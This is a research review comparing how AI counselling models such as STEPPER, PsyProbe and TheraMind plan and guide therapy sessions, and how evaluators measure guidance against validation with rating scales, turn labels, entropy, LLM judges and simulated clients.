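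To check the judge, three people compared the preferred and rejected versions in 100 cases. Their majority choice matched the judge's for 79% of replies and 80% of plans, compared with about 50% for guessing. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for human raters, but about one pair in five may train STEPPER to favour a version these raters would not choose.

### A designer who thinks one failure defines her

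In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a client says, "I feel like this failure defines me as a designer." STEPPER replies that this is an all-or-nothing conclusion and suggests placing the mistake somewhere between a "minor setback" and a "career-ending failure". This is the continuum technique, in which a client who sees only two extremes places an experience on a scale between them. A version of STEPPER trained without plans offers only emotional reassurance to a designer with a similar worry.

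The paper includes only this one exchange, so I use an invented session to show what the whole plan might involve. Suppose a café rejected the designer's work and hired someone else. In the diagnostic stage, she says she has stopped contacting new clients, which is the surface problem. The problem is worst when she opens a half-written email to a bakery, which is the trigger.

When the counsellor asks what goes through her mind at that moment, she says, "I just feel sick." That is a feeling, so the counsellor stays on the same action and asks what she imagines will happen if she sends the email. "They'll see I'm not a real designer," she says. "The café showed what I am." The counsellor now has the automatic thought and can move to the next action.

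The planner reads this and chooses the continuum technique. The action list below adapts one that Lee and colleagues give for a client who thinks she will never control her craving for sweets.

1. Introduce the continuum idea. The counsellor says that losing the café job clearly hurt, then suggests a scale from 0, a minor setback, to 100, a failure that ends a career. If she doesn't see the point, the counsellor stays here and explains it differently.
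2. Describe both extreme ends. The counsellor asks what would really end a designer's career. She says copying someone's logo and getting sued. A minor setback would be a typo on a menu.
3. Place failure on continuum. She puts the café job at 90. The counsellor doesn't argue, and advances.
4. Compare other design failures. Where would she put a friend who missed a deadline and lost a client? She says 30. What about a designer who took a deposit and disappeared? She says 95.
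5. Revisit the first rating. The counsellor asks whether the café job still belongs at 90, right next to the designer who disappeared. She moves it to 50, because the café paid her and is still using her menu.
6. Form a balanced thought. She comes up with "I got that job wrong, and I've got others right." If she had said "I'm a brilliant designer", the counsellor might have stayed, because she probably wouldn't believe it an hour later.
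7. End session. The counsellor asks what she wants to remember and says goodbye.

A model could easily go wrong at the third action by trying to persuade her out of the belief, which her rating of 90 shows she still holds. This action is only meant to get a rating, and the next one gives her something to compare it with. When she lowers the rating in the fifth action, she does so for her own reasons, as Padesky's version of guided discovery requires.

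Even so, the email to the bakery is still in her drafts. She may go on avoiding new clients, although the counsellor has carried out every action correctly. The stay-or-advance rule can't make up for a plan that leaves out what the client most needs to do. A better plan might have used a behavioural experiment, which is also among the 12 strategies. She could predict how the bakery will respond, send the email and compare the answer with her prediction.

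### Where a plan without actions stops short

CACTUS, an earlier dataset that a different team released in 2024, contains 31,577 English CBT conversations. Each has a plan, but the plan doesn't break the chosen strategy into ordered actions. CAMEL is a counselling model trained on CACTUS. PSY-STEP adapted its 12 strategies from CACTUS, so the two datasets use much the same techniques and differ mainly in how much detail they give about them.

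A CACTUS-style plan for the designer might be to use the continuum technique to help her see her failure less starkly. The model could introduce the scale and then ask whether there is a more balanced way to see what happened. If she says "I suppose so", the plan looks complete, even though she hasn't described the ends of the scale or compared the café job with anything else. Without an action list, the model has no record that those steps are missing.

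Lee and colleagues print a CAMEL reply to a client who is afraid of losing a job because customer numbers are down, but who admits that the manager hasn't said anything to suggest it. CAMEL tells the client that the feelings are valid even if they aren't based on concrete evidence, and asks what a more balanced view might be. It doesn't use what the client said about the manager, which is the most useful detail the client has offered.

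STEPPER does use it with a similar client, who has noticed that the manager never complained and wonders whether the lack of customers is entirely their own fault. STEPPER says that the manager's feedback suggests other factors are involved, then asks how knowing this changes the client's feelings about the job. This is more specific than CAMEL's question, but it isn't quite accurate, because the manager hadn't given any feedback, and a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than praise. CAMEL's vaguer question at least leaves the conclusion to the client.

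STEPPER scored higher than CAMEL in the team's tests, but this doesn't show that the action list made the difference, because the two models were also trained on different conversations. The team tested a version of STEPPER without planning, but this removed both the plan and the actions. A version that removed only the actions would have been more informative. A larger model might be able to work out the missing steps itself, in which case written actions would matter most for small models like STEPPER.

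### Offering the model a menu of moves

Baldo and colleagues tried a simpler approach that needs no training. They turned their ten therapeutic moves into tools, which are functions the model can call while preparing a reply. Tools usually look something up or run a program, but these return instructions on how to write the reply.

Before every turn, the model has to call at least one tool, each of which comes with a description of when to use it and when not to. The description for reflecting or validating, for example, includes a test: "Could the person have said this about themselves?" If not, the model is adding its own interpretation and should call a different tool. (There is also an eleventh tool for greetings and other turns that involve no therapeutic move.)

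If the model calls the skill-building tool, it receives advice to introduce the skill in plain language, teach one part at a time and alternate between explaining and practising. It writes to the client only after that.

When models continued a clinician's session, the tools cut the share of turns that asked for information from 64.4% to 44.1% and doubled the share that reflected or validated, from 18.2% to 36.4%. Both changes brought the models closer to the clinicians' own shares.

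The effect was much smaller when the model led the session from the start. Questions fell only from 46.0% to 43.2%, and reflecting or validating rose from 44.8% to 49.4%. This setup is closer to how people use chat models, since a clinician has rarely conducted the first half of the session.

Baldo and colleagues also compared the tools with listing the moves in the system prompt. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's use of a move and the clinicians' use of it.

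| Model | No list | List in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The list in the prompt made little difference, but the tools nearly halved the average gap. Most of the improvement came from GPT 5.6 Terra, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed much less.

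Tool calls may help because they make the model choose a move before it writes anything, much as STEPPER names its action first. By the thirtieth turn, a model can easily overlook a list of moves in its prompt. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the prompt described the moves but apparently didn't include the writing advice that the tools return. Some of the benefit may come from getting that advice just when the model can use it.

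The tools also made a model more likely to choose the same move as the clinician. The team sampled up to four replies at each point and checked whether at least one matched. With four samples, the match rate rose from 55% to 63% when the correct moves were those that most of the five psychologists had labelled, and from 66% to 73% when any one psychologist's label was enough. They reported an overall gain of 7 to 9 percentage points. The four-sample rates overstate how often a client would get a matching reply, because a client receives only one, but the tools helped at every number of samples.

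Even with the tools, the models rarely taught skills when they led the session. We would expect this if they lack a plan, because each tool call covers only one turn and a menu doesn't show that an exercise is due. A list of actions like STEPPER's could include the exercise in advance, and the tools could then help with the wording. Combining the two seems well worth testing.

#### Adding counsellors' habits to the choice

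A menu still leaves the choice to the model's judgement. *MentalGuide* (He and Lu, 2026) combines that judgement with data on what counsellors usually do. Licensed psychologists labelled real Chinese counselling conversations with seven client states, such as self-denial or changing the subject, and six counsellor strategies. He and Lu used these labels to calculate how often counsellors responded to each state with each strategy.

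At each turn, a language model identifies the client's state and ranks its top three choices of strategy. First place is worth 72 points, second 64 and third 36. The system then adds the percentage of the time counsellors use each strategy in that state, and the two strategies with the highest totals guide the reply.

Suppose a client is criticising herself harshly, and counsellors in the data respond to such clients with reassurance 50% of the time, direct guidance 10% and analysis 10% (invented percentages). The model ranks guidance first, analysis second and reassurance third. The totals are 86 for reassurance, 82 for guidance and 74 for analysis, so the client gets the two options with the highest totals, reassurance and guidance. Without the data on counsellors, she would have got guidance and analysis.

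With DeepSeek-V3, the system included all of the counsellor's strategies in 52.45% of turns, compared with 38.68% without the data on counsellors and 33.33% when the model simply played the role of a counsellor. So the data helps a model imitate counsellors, but the model would also pick up any bad habits they have.

The percentages also stay the same throughout a session, although He and Lu found that counsellors asked fewer questions and made more suggestions as sessions went on. The model has to account for this shift when it ranks the strategies. *Simulating Human-Like Counseling* (2026) builds the order of strategies into its data, using whole strategy paths annotated by experts to guide the generation of 68,000 Chinese support conversations.

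### Asking about what is missing

PsyProbe, the system that Park and colleagues built for the exploration stage, has no list of actions. It keeps a record of what it knows about the client under six headings and asks about the gaps. For the designer, the record might look like this after a few minutes:

| Heading | What it covers | What PsyProbe might know |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | The problem she describes | She has stopped contacting new clients |
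| Predisposing | What made her vulnerable | Nothing yet |
| Precipitating | What set the problem off | The café rejected her work |
| Perpetuating | What keeps it going | She may be avoiding emails (weak evidence) |
| Protective | Strengths and support | Nothing yet |
| Impact | Effects on daily life | Nothing yet |

PsyProbe gives each heading a gap score, which is higher if the information is missing, poorly supported or out of date. It then writes possible questions about the headings with the highest scores. Here it might ask how the worry affects her days, or whether she felt like this before the café job. It usually wouldn't ask about her strengths yet.

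Another part of the system picks two types of response from motivational interviewing, such as a reflection and an open question, and drafts a reply. A critic (the same language model with different instructions) compares the draft with the client's last message and with recent replies. It can keep, replace or remove the draft's question, or add one if there is none. This gives PsyProbe a way to avoid repeating questions, which a simple instruction to ask more questions wouldn't do.

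Park and colleagues tested PsyProbe with 27 people in Korea, who discussed their own real concerns. Each person had three sessions of up to 20 minutes in random order, one with PsyProbe, one with a plain GPT counsellor and one with a certified human counsellor.

| Measure | Plain GPT | PsyProbe | Human counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of utterances that were questions | 0.263 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
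| Understanding of the core issue (1–5) | 1.15 | 3.37 | not rated |
| Naturalness (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Wish to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |

PsyProbe asked questions about as often as the human counsellor, and people were much keener to continue with it than with plain GPT. Some said plain GPT ended the conversation too soon. The extra questions barely improved empathy, and both systems were well behind the human on that measure.

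The comparison favours PsyProbe in one respect, because the team instructed plain GPT to follow Rogers's principles, which lead a counsellor to reflect more and ask less. Plain GPT would have been harder to beat if the team had simply told it to ask good questions. The counsellor who conducted the human sessions also rated how well the systems understood the core issue, so those scores depend on one person's view of good exploration.

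The human counsellor's questioning rate of 0.830 is far above the 27.4% of turns in which the clinicians studied by Baldo and colleagues asked for information. The two studies count questions differently, and one covers only short first conversations. But the gap suggests that no single rate of questioning is right, and that a model which asks constantly may do well for 20 minutes and badly after that.

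PsyProbe only explores, so it never has to decide when to move on to another phase. *PhaseMI* (2026) is a motivational interviewing dataset built around that decision. One language model plays the therapist, another plays the client and a third supervises. The framework uses all three to control when the conversation moves from exploring to guiding and then to choosing. Compared with the best alternative dataset, coverage improved by 12.3% for exploring, 37.6% for guiding and 61.1% for choosing.

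The gains are largest in the later phases, which fits the idea that conversations without explicit control tend to linger in the early ones. But coverage doesn't measure whether the moves came at the right time, so a supervisor that pushed every client into choosing would also raise coverage.

### Planning across several sessions

A course of therapy lasts for weeks, and a plan that works in one session may turn out to be wrong for the client. *TheraMind* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-loop system, running on DeepSeek-V3, that can change its approach between sessions.

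At every turn, the first loop identifies the client's emotion, how strong it is, and whether the client is cooperative or resistant. It searches earlier sessions for anything relevant, picks a response strategy, works out which phase of the therapy the session has reached, and writes the reply. In the paper's example, a simulated patient describes a distressing dream about their mother. The system finds that in the previous session the patient used a rib as a metaphor for their mother's heavy expectations, and connects that metaphor to the dream.

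The second loop runs after each session. A language model reads the transcript and scores how well the current therapy worked. Another step uses the score and the transcript to decide whether to keep that therapy or switch. If a client isn't engaging with CBT techniques, for instance, the system might move to a more client-centred approach. A system with this design could therefore decide that a client needs less guidance, which STEPPER can't do.

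Hu and colleagues simulated six sessions with each of 100 patients, based on real Chinese case reports. Raters scored the results from 0 to 3. Over several sessions, TheraMind averaged 2.76, compared with 2.33 for DeepSeek-V3 without the two loops.

The ability to switch therapies seems to have contributed least to TheraMind's advantage over plain DeepSeek-V3. That advantage was 0.70 points for coherence between sessions but only 0.19 for flexibility, the measure that switching should improve most. The full system also won 75% of comparisons against an otherwise identical version without memory, and 67% against one without therapy selection. Remembering the client may therefore matter more than choosing between therapies, at least in this test.

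The test could hardly show the full value of switching therapies, because the team had given each simulated patient a guide with goals for all six sessions before the first one began. The patients' progress was therefore partly set in advance, and a better choice of therapy couldn't change it much. The system also judges a therapy only from what the patient says in the session, while a human therapist would usually want to know whether the patient had slept, gone back to work or felt less depressed since the last appointment.

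## How do evaluators tell guidance from validation in a transcript?

To assess whether a counselling model guides its clients, researchers define what counts as guidance, then look for it by rating whole sessions, labelling individual turns, asking the client, or giving the transcript to another language model. These methods can usually show whether a counsellor asked a question or reflected a feeling. They are much less reliable for judging whether the counsellor challenged a belief, and few of them measure whether a step came at the right moment.

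### Rating a whole session for skill

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is the usual test of how well a therapist does CBT. A rater scores a session on 11 skills from 0 to 6 each, for a maximum of 66. The usual pass mark is 40.

Six of the items cover general skills. *CCD-CBT* (2026), a paper on a CBT counselling system, lists them as agenda setting, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and pacing. The other five are specific to CBT: guided discovery, focusing on the thoughts and behaviours that matter most, having a strategy for change, applying techniques, and homework. *CCD-CBT* counts six CBT items, which would bring the total to 12 instead of 11.

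Only two CTRS items, understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, come close to measuring validation. A counsellor who only validated could get full marks on both and still score just 12 points, plus perhaps a few for collaboration. Evaluators should therefore be able to use the CTRS to spot a counsellor who never guides. The scale also has one item for the planned strategy and another for how skilfully the therapist applies the techniques.

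The total can still mislead. A therapist with full marks on the six general items has 36 points and needs only four of the 30 available for CBT skills to reach the pass mark of 40. A well-organised session with hardly any CBT in it could therefore pass, though such a session would be unusual. The scores for individual items are more useful for telling guidance from validation.

Raters also disagree. *TherapyGym* (2026), which tests and trains therapy chatbots, cites a reliability of 0.59 from a 1986 study of the scale. Roughly speaking, three fifths of the variation in scores came from real differences between sessions, and the rest from the raters and other noise.

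*TherapyGym* also has an LLM judge that scores ten-turn conversations on all 11 items. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with those of human raters. This can't be compared directly with the figure for human raters, even though the two are close, because they measure different things and come from different material. Ten turns also leave little room to set an agenda or agree on homework, so a low mark for those items may only reflect the length of the conversation.

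Therapists sometimes leave out a technique for a good reason, and a simple checklist would penalise them for it. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) addresses this when scoring a related scale, the CTS-Psy. A language model gives each item 0 if the therapist was wrong to omit it, and 1 if the therapist either did it or was right to leave it out. Few other scoring rules take timing into account. However, a session full of guided discovery and a session with none could both get a 1 for that item, so the total doesn't show how much the therapist guided.

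### Labelling each turn

Other measures describe what a counsellor does without grading it. The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) has 60 items, written with little jargon and drawn from eight approaches to therapy. A rater marks how typical each item was of the session. Baldo and colleagues filtered these items and grouped them into their ten moves to label single turns.

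Evaluators label a turn by its purpose, which isn't always obvious from its grammar. A counsellor might ask "When the panic started, what did you notice first in your body?" to get information, but "What evidence supports that idea, and what evidence pushes against it?" to challenge a belief.

Five licensed psychologists, none of whom had helped design the moves, labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human transcripts. Baldo and colleagues measured the psychologists' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Partial matches earned partial credit, so if one psychologist called a turn both a reflection and a question and another called it only a question, they got half credit for sharing one label out of two.

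Agreement between pairs of psychologists averaged 0.627, which is moderate. No pair was far from this average, so the disagreement didn't come from one unusual psychologist. But agreement varied a lot between moves. The table also shows how well the team's automatic labeller agreed with the psychologists.

| Move | Agreement among psychologists | Agreement with automatic labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 0.710 | 0.761 |
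| Reflecting or validating | 0.652 | 0.674 |
| Teaching or rehearsing a skill | 0.592 | 0.670 |
| Planning an action | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Interpreting | 0.454 | 0.539 |
| Challenging a belief | 0.335 | 0.467 |
| Strengthening reasons for change | 0.185 | 0.326 |

The psychologists probably agreed less on challenges because challenges are hard to recognise. A therapist who asks "Has anyone ever laughed at you in a meeting?" may want a fact, or may want the client to doubt her fear. Challenges were also rare, with a count of 66 compared with 1,472 for requests for information, and rare labels tend to have lower alphas. But the psychologists agreed much better on teaching a skill (79) and explaining how something works (34), which were about as rare or rarer.

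We therefore can't conclude much about whether models challenge clients enough. The models challenged slightly more often than the clinicians did, but another psychologist's labels could easily have reversed such a small difference. The automatic labeller doesn't settle this, because it had no agreed standard to match. We can be much more confident that models ask far more questions than clinicians and hardly ever teach skills, since those gaps are large and the psychologists agreed better on those labels.

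Chiu and colleagues' framework, BOLT, has a similar weakness. Its classifier had a macro-F1 score of 57.7%, far above the 14.1% for random labelling. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each behaviour, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. If the classifier missed real examples about as often as it raised false alarms, it would find about 58 of every 100 real examples of a behaviour, and about 42 of every 100 examples it reported would be wrong.

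BOLT also has no category for challenging a client, so it can't be used to measure how often models do this. It has six categories for reflections and three for questions. One of the three covers questions about the client's perspective, which might include some challenges. Chiu and colleagues add that the framework measures what a therapist does and when, but not how skilfully they do it.

#### When accuracy hides the errors

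*CounselReflect* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check their own counselling conversations turn by turn. It includes 12 measures from specialised models, one of which classifies each turn as having no reflection, a simple reflection or a complex one. This measure was right 70.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.36 out of 1.

Both figures can be true if most turns contain no reflection. If 70% of turns had none, for example, a program that always answered "no reflection" would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.27. The real tool did only somewhat better than that, so it would be poor at comparing how often two counsellors reflect. Its measure of support strategies scored 0.50.

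Li and colleagues also offer 69 measures based on written criteria, among them Socratic questioning, agenda setting and therapist validation. These are more relevant to telling guidance from validation, but an LLM judge scores them, and the team had no expert labels to test the judge against. They asked 20 users and six mental health professionals about the tool, and both groups were fairly satisfied with it and trusted it. But people can trust a wrong score, and a neat report that quotes the conversation may make that more likely.

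#### Experts may not share a right answer

Better classifiers would help only up to a point. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), eight experts rated model replies without knowing which CBT strategy the model had used, and could not agree on the best strategy for a client's message. They were most confident in their ratings of empathetic acknowledgement but agreed least on those ratings. They could all see that the model was validating the client, but differed on how well it did so.

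Some tests reward a model for choosing the same move as the original therapist. If experts would choose differently, some of the model's "errors" are reasonable choices another therapist would have made.

### Does a varied counsellor guide better?

A counsellor who uses only one strategy is probably not following a plan, so researchers sometimes measure how varied a counsellor's strategies are. The standard measure of variety is entropy:

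*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of turns that use strategy *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a counsellor with four strategies might reflect in 85% of turns and use questions, advice and planning in 5% each.

- Reflection contributes −0.85 × ln 0.85, which is 0.138.
- Each of the other three contributes −0.05 × ln 0.05, which is 0.150.
- The total is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.59.

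If the counsellor used each strategy 25% of the time, the entropy would be ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible with four strategies.

A low score could therefore indicate a model that reflects almost all the time. But a model that asked questions in 85% of its turns would also score 0.59, and so would one that gave advice in 85%. The formula uses only the sizes of the shares, not which strategy each belongs to.

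Entropy also does not depend on the order of the turns. Suppose a 20-turn session has five questions, then five reflections, five suggestions and five turns of planning. Its entropy would be the same if the counsellor planned first and only later asked what was wrong, even though that session would make no sense. A counsellor who picked one of the four strategies at random each turn would score close to the maximum, while a therapist who spent most of a session on one exposure exercise, for good reasons, would score badly.

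Entropy is best used as a warning sign. If a model scores very low, somebody should read its transcripts to find out what it keeps doing. A high score is not evidence that the model responded to the client.

### Asking the client

Clients know some things that a transcript doesn't show, such as whether they left feeling lost. Evaluators can ask them directly with the *Session Reactions Scale-3*. Rihacek (2023) traces the scale to work in the 1980s that sorted clients' reactions to important moments in therapy into helpful and hindering ones.

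The full scale has 33 items. *Session Reactions Scale-3* also describes a 15-item version, which the researchers tested on 265 clients. It gives either separate scores for helpful and hindering reactions or one overall score. Clients rate each statement from 1 to 5.

NovoPsych's *Session Reactions Scale* (2023), a printed copy of the short version, includes the statement "I feel a lack of direction or guidance from my therapist." Another item measures whether the client feels emotionally relieved or less burdened, which validation alone might achieve. A client could report both relief and a lack of direction after the same session, which the separate items would show but a single satisfaction score wouldn't.

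The scale measures reactions soon after a session, and these can be misleading about whether the session helped. A client who has just done an exposure exercise may report feeling worse than when she started, even though she needed the exercise. Another may feel much better after her counsellor takes her side in an argument, and then behave worse towards her partner. These ratings are most useful alongside a record of how the client was doing weeks later.

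This scale is also easy to confuse with the Session Rating Scale, which has the same initials but is a very short measure of the working alliance. The difference matters because a client can have a good alliance with her counsellor and still have hindering reactions. Simulated clients present a further difficulty, because nobody has felt relieved or lost and the language model is predicting what such a client would say.

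### Good replies from models, and why they aren't enough

Many studies compare single replies from models and therapists, and the models often score higher. Napiwotzki (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, compared six language models from 2024 with eight psychotherapists in training on behavioural activation, the part of CBT that gets depressed people to do things again. Each responded to ten scenes from therapy, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult task. Two licensed therapists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

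| Rating before extra training | Trainees | Models | Agreement between the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.14 | 4.33 | 0.78 |
| Quality of validation | 2.78 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| Adherence to the therapy | 2.79 | 3.31 | 0.55 |

The models were ahead on all three, although these gaps narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. The trainees improved after a workshop and five weeks with the training materials, but the models, given the same materials in their prompts, stayed ahead. By then the gaps in empathy and adherence were significant.

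The trainees had some disadvantages. Most were in their second year, and they wrote their answers by hand in a 90-minute test that also included 20 multiple-choice questions. A program doesn't get tired, so it can write a warm, full reply more easily. Still, the raters were blind and the differences in empathy were large, so it seems that these models could write more empathetic replies than trainees under exam conditions.

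In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions that people had posted on a website. Both groups found answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama clearer, more respectful and more supportive than those therapists had written for the website. Neither group was particularly good at telling which answers came from a model. Even so, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist for support.

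These show fairly well that models can validate people in writing, but not that models can guide anyone, because guidance depends on what the counsellor does with the client's answer. A reply that ends with "What do you think would happen if you sent the email?" could be starting a planned experiment or just keeping the conversation going, and a reader can't tell which until the client has answered. Comparing single replies may even favour the counsellor who guides less carefully, since a short question can seem inadequate next to three paragraphs of sympathy and advice.

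Some benchmarks score guidance from single replies. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) brings together the measures from three mental health benchmarks, and its measure of guidance is whether a reply offers clear, actionable steps. A list of five tips would count as excellent guidance on this measure even if the client had already tried all five, which a counsellor could find out by asking.

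Napiwotzki's test came a little closer, because it also asked participants how they would continue the therapy. Their answers show whether they have a sensible plan, but not whether they could carry it out with a client who says "I don't see the point."

### Waiting to see whether the model takes the lead

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model being tested a chance to move a session forward by itself. A language model plays 100 clients, each in a session of 40 to 50 turns. A script takes every client through five phases, from building trust and describing the problem to trying out new behaviour and ending the session.

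At chosen points, the client says something that calls for a particular skill. For example, a client might say he wishes he could talk face to face with his father, who has died. Evaluators then check whether the model suggests the "empty chair" technique, in which a client speaks to an absent person as though they were sitting in the room.

The most useful part for our question is the Progression measure. Once a phase has clearly finished, the client gives the conversation no direction for several turns. A counsellor with a plan should then move to the next phase, while one who only responds to the client will probably reflect the same feeling again or ask for more detail. Entropy and turn counts would miss this difference because they don't record whether a phase was over.

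A language model scores the sessions by comparing two counsellors at a time on 12 abilities. Chen and colleagues convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning a comparison. Empathy and progression were quite separate. PsyLLM, a model specialised for counselling, rated slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy (139 to 131) but far lower on progression (73 to 191).

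Two professional counsellors checked the judge on 30 pairs of sessions. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Counsellors being compared | Judge and each expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 1.00 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both weak | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Both strong | 0.58 and 0.57 | 0.85 |

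The judge easily distinguished a strong model from a weak one, but it was much less dependable when both were strong, the comparison developers are most likely to care about. Chen and colleagues point out that the experts also found these cases hardest. But the experts' agreement with each other was still 0.85, where 1 is perfect, so trained people could see a difference that the judge often missed. The check pooled the abilities, so it doesn't give a separate figure for progression.

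Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the test. The client controls where the session goes, except in the empty turns. A model might pass by moving on whenever the client goes quiet, even if it can't lead a client who keeps changing the subject. They suggest adding a mode in which the client only responds, so the model has to lead throughout.

### Can a language model judge counselling?

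LLM judges are cheap and can read thousands of sessions, so most of the studies here use them. One known fault is that they favour a session because of where it appears in the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' early tests, the session shown first won 56.8% of comparisons and the one shown second won 37.5%, even though the team had swapped the order. Showing the two sessions in alternating pieces nearly removed the bias.

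Scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced the retired judges of one benchmark with newer models, the same replies got lower scores on almost every measure. Scores fell most for empathy, active listening and holistic understanding, and changed less for safety. So a new counselling model may score lower on empathy than last year's model simply because the judge is stricter.

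Evaluators can also differ widely on guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one model's replies an average of 2.98 out of 10 for guidance, while Llama 3.3 gave that model 5.50. A score of 5 is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

Sprigler and colleagues found that model rankings were similar whichever judges they used, and the rankings for empathy hardly changed. Benchmarks disagreed mostly because they defined their measures differently. Scores for "specificity", "relevance" and "active listening" are all meant to measure how well a reply fits the person's concerns, but several models' rankings changed depending on which score the judge used. The word "guidance" is at least as vague, so two studies that report it may have measured different things.

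Judges can also agree because they share a bias. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared four LLM judges with human experts on simulated counselling in Japanese. The judges often gave credit for a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning, even when emotional depth was limited. The experts criticised the same set of sessions for directiveness and shallow reflection. If this is typical, an LLM judge may overrate a model that follows a visible plan, which would favour the guided systems that researchers most want to test.

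Individual experts' scores were also unreliable. The reliability of a single expert's score was between 0.20 and 0.26 for four of the five measures. For the fifth, how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against change, it was 0.03, which means almost no agreement. Averaging the panel's scores made them much more reliable for the first four measures. If a study checks its judge against only one or two experts, the result may therefore depend more on which experts were chosen than on how well the judge scores.

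### Clients who are too easy to help

Agreement on softening was low partly because the simulated clients put up so little resistance that the experts rarely had anything to rate. The experts described the clients as compliant, formal and repetitive, and gave them an average of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness.

Cooperative clients make guidance much harder to measure because almost any plan works with them, as it did with the swimmer who readily admitted that she had no evidence of being judged. The counsellor never has to use the skills that matter most in guided therapy, such as noticing that a step has failed.

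In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated clients more difficult. Eight experienced counsellors first played difficult clients in conversations with existing support systems and described what went wrong. The team then built a simulated client who says little, rejects suggestions, withholds personal details and can become more upset as the conversation goes on.

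They tested 17 systems with an ordinary simulated client and with the difficult one. With the ordinary client, several models scored a perfect 5 out of 5 for empathy, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. With the difficult client, nearly all scores fell sharply. Even GPT-5.4 did much worse, though it was the best model overall: its score for keeping the client engaged fell from 4.94 to 1.82.

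Yang and colleagues also added two measures that separate guidance from validation unusually well:

- **Guided Exploration** rewards a counsellor for helping clients clarify the problem through questions, reflections and summaries before giving advice. Asking mechanical or badly timed questions earns a low score.
- **Balanced Emotional Support** rewards accepting the client's feelings without agreeing blindly, reassuring too much or reinforcing a one-sided view.

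With difficult clients, the systems did better on Balanced Emotional Support, where the highest score was 3.46 out of 5, than on Guided Exploration, where it was 2.04. This seems to support the complaint that models validate better than they guide, but the team didn't report these measures for ordinary clients, so we can't tell how much of the low score is due to the client. They also didn't check the judge against experts on either measure.

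Yang and colleagues did check the judge on ten general measures, using the eight systems that the counsellors had tried. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for improving the client's mood to 0.76 for avoiding repetition, with empathy at only 0.28. With eight systems, even a correlation of 0.66 could be chance, and only two of the ten were statistically significant. They explain the figure for mood by noting that the judge gave every system a very low score, which left little variation to correlate.

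The simulation itself may account for some of those low scores. At each turn, there is a 30% chance that the client's emotional state has to get worse, and the model playing the client is instructed to blame the counsellor's last reply. Even a counsellor who said everything right would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten turns without this happening. A test that worsens the client's mood at random can't fairly measure how well a counsellor improves it, even though real clients also sometimes get upset for reasons the counsellor could not have foreseen.

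A counsellor's score also depends on which model plays the client. SoulChat2.0, a Chinese counselling model, scored 2.10 for Guided Exploration when GPT-4o played the difficult client and 1.24 when the much smaller Qwen3-8B did. The smaller model had trouble sustaining a long conversation and reacting to the quality of the counsellor's replies, so even a good question might not draw a response that showed it was good.

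## Do guiding systems help clients more than validating ones?

In simulated sessions, models that follow a therapeutic plan do better than models that mostly reflect feelings and ask for more detail, but this advantage is much harder to find with real people. Structured chatbots have reduced symptoms more than no treatment, but in a trial that compared one with ordinary ChatGPT, depression improved by almost the same amount in both groups.

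### STEPPER and its rivals

Lee and colleagues tested STEPPER, their model for carrying out a CBT plan one action at a time, on 324 client profiles that were not in its training data. GPT-4o played each client in a session of up to 20 turns, which the client could end early. GPT-4o then scored the counsellor from 0 to 6 on several CTRS skills.

Six other models counselled the same clients. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were prompted to act as skilled CBT counsellors. CAMEL was trained on CACTUS, whose plans lack action lists, and Llama-Psych8k was trained on counselling records without any plans. The other two, SmileChat and CBT-LLM, were Chinese models.

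The table leaves out Gemini and the Chinese models, and includes three versions of STEPPER. The final version had preference training as well as planning.

| Skill (0–6) | GPT-4o | Llama-Psych8k | CAMEL | STEPPER, no planning | STEPPER, planning | Final STEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 5.63 | 5.74 | 5.75 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 5.85 |
| Understanding | 3.74 | 4.01 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
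| Guided discovery | 3.94 | 4.58 | 4.63 | 4.14 | 5.00 | 4.94 |
| Focus | 3.73 | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.14 | 5.01 | 5.11 |
| Strategy | 2.58 | 4.59 | 4.49 | 3.15 | 4.69 | 4.75 |

The complaint about validating models fits GPT-4o well. It scored almost as high as the final STEPPER on interpersonal effectiveness, the item closest to warmth, but only a little more than half as high on strategy.

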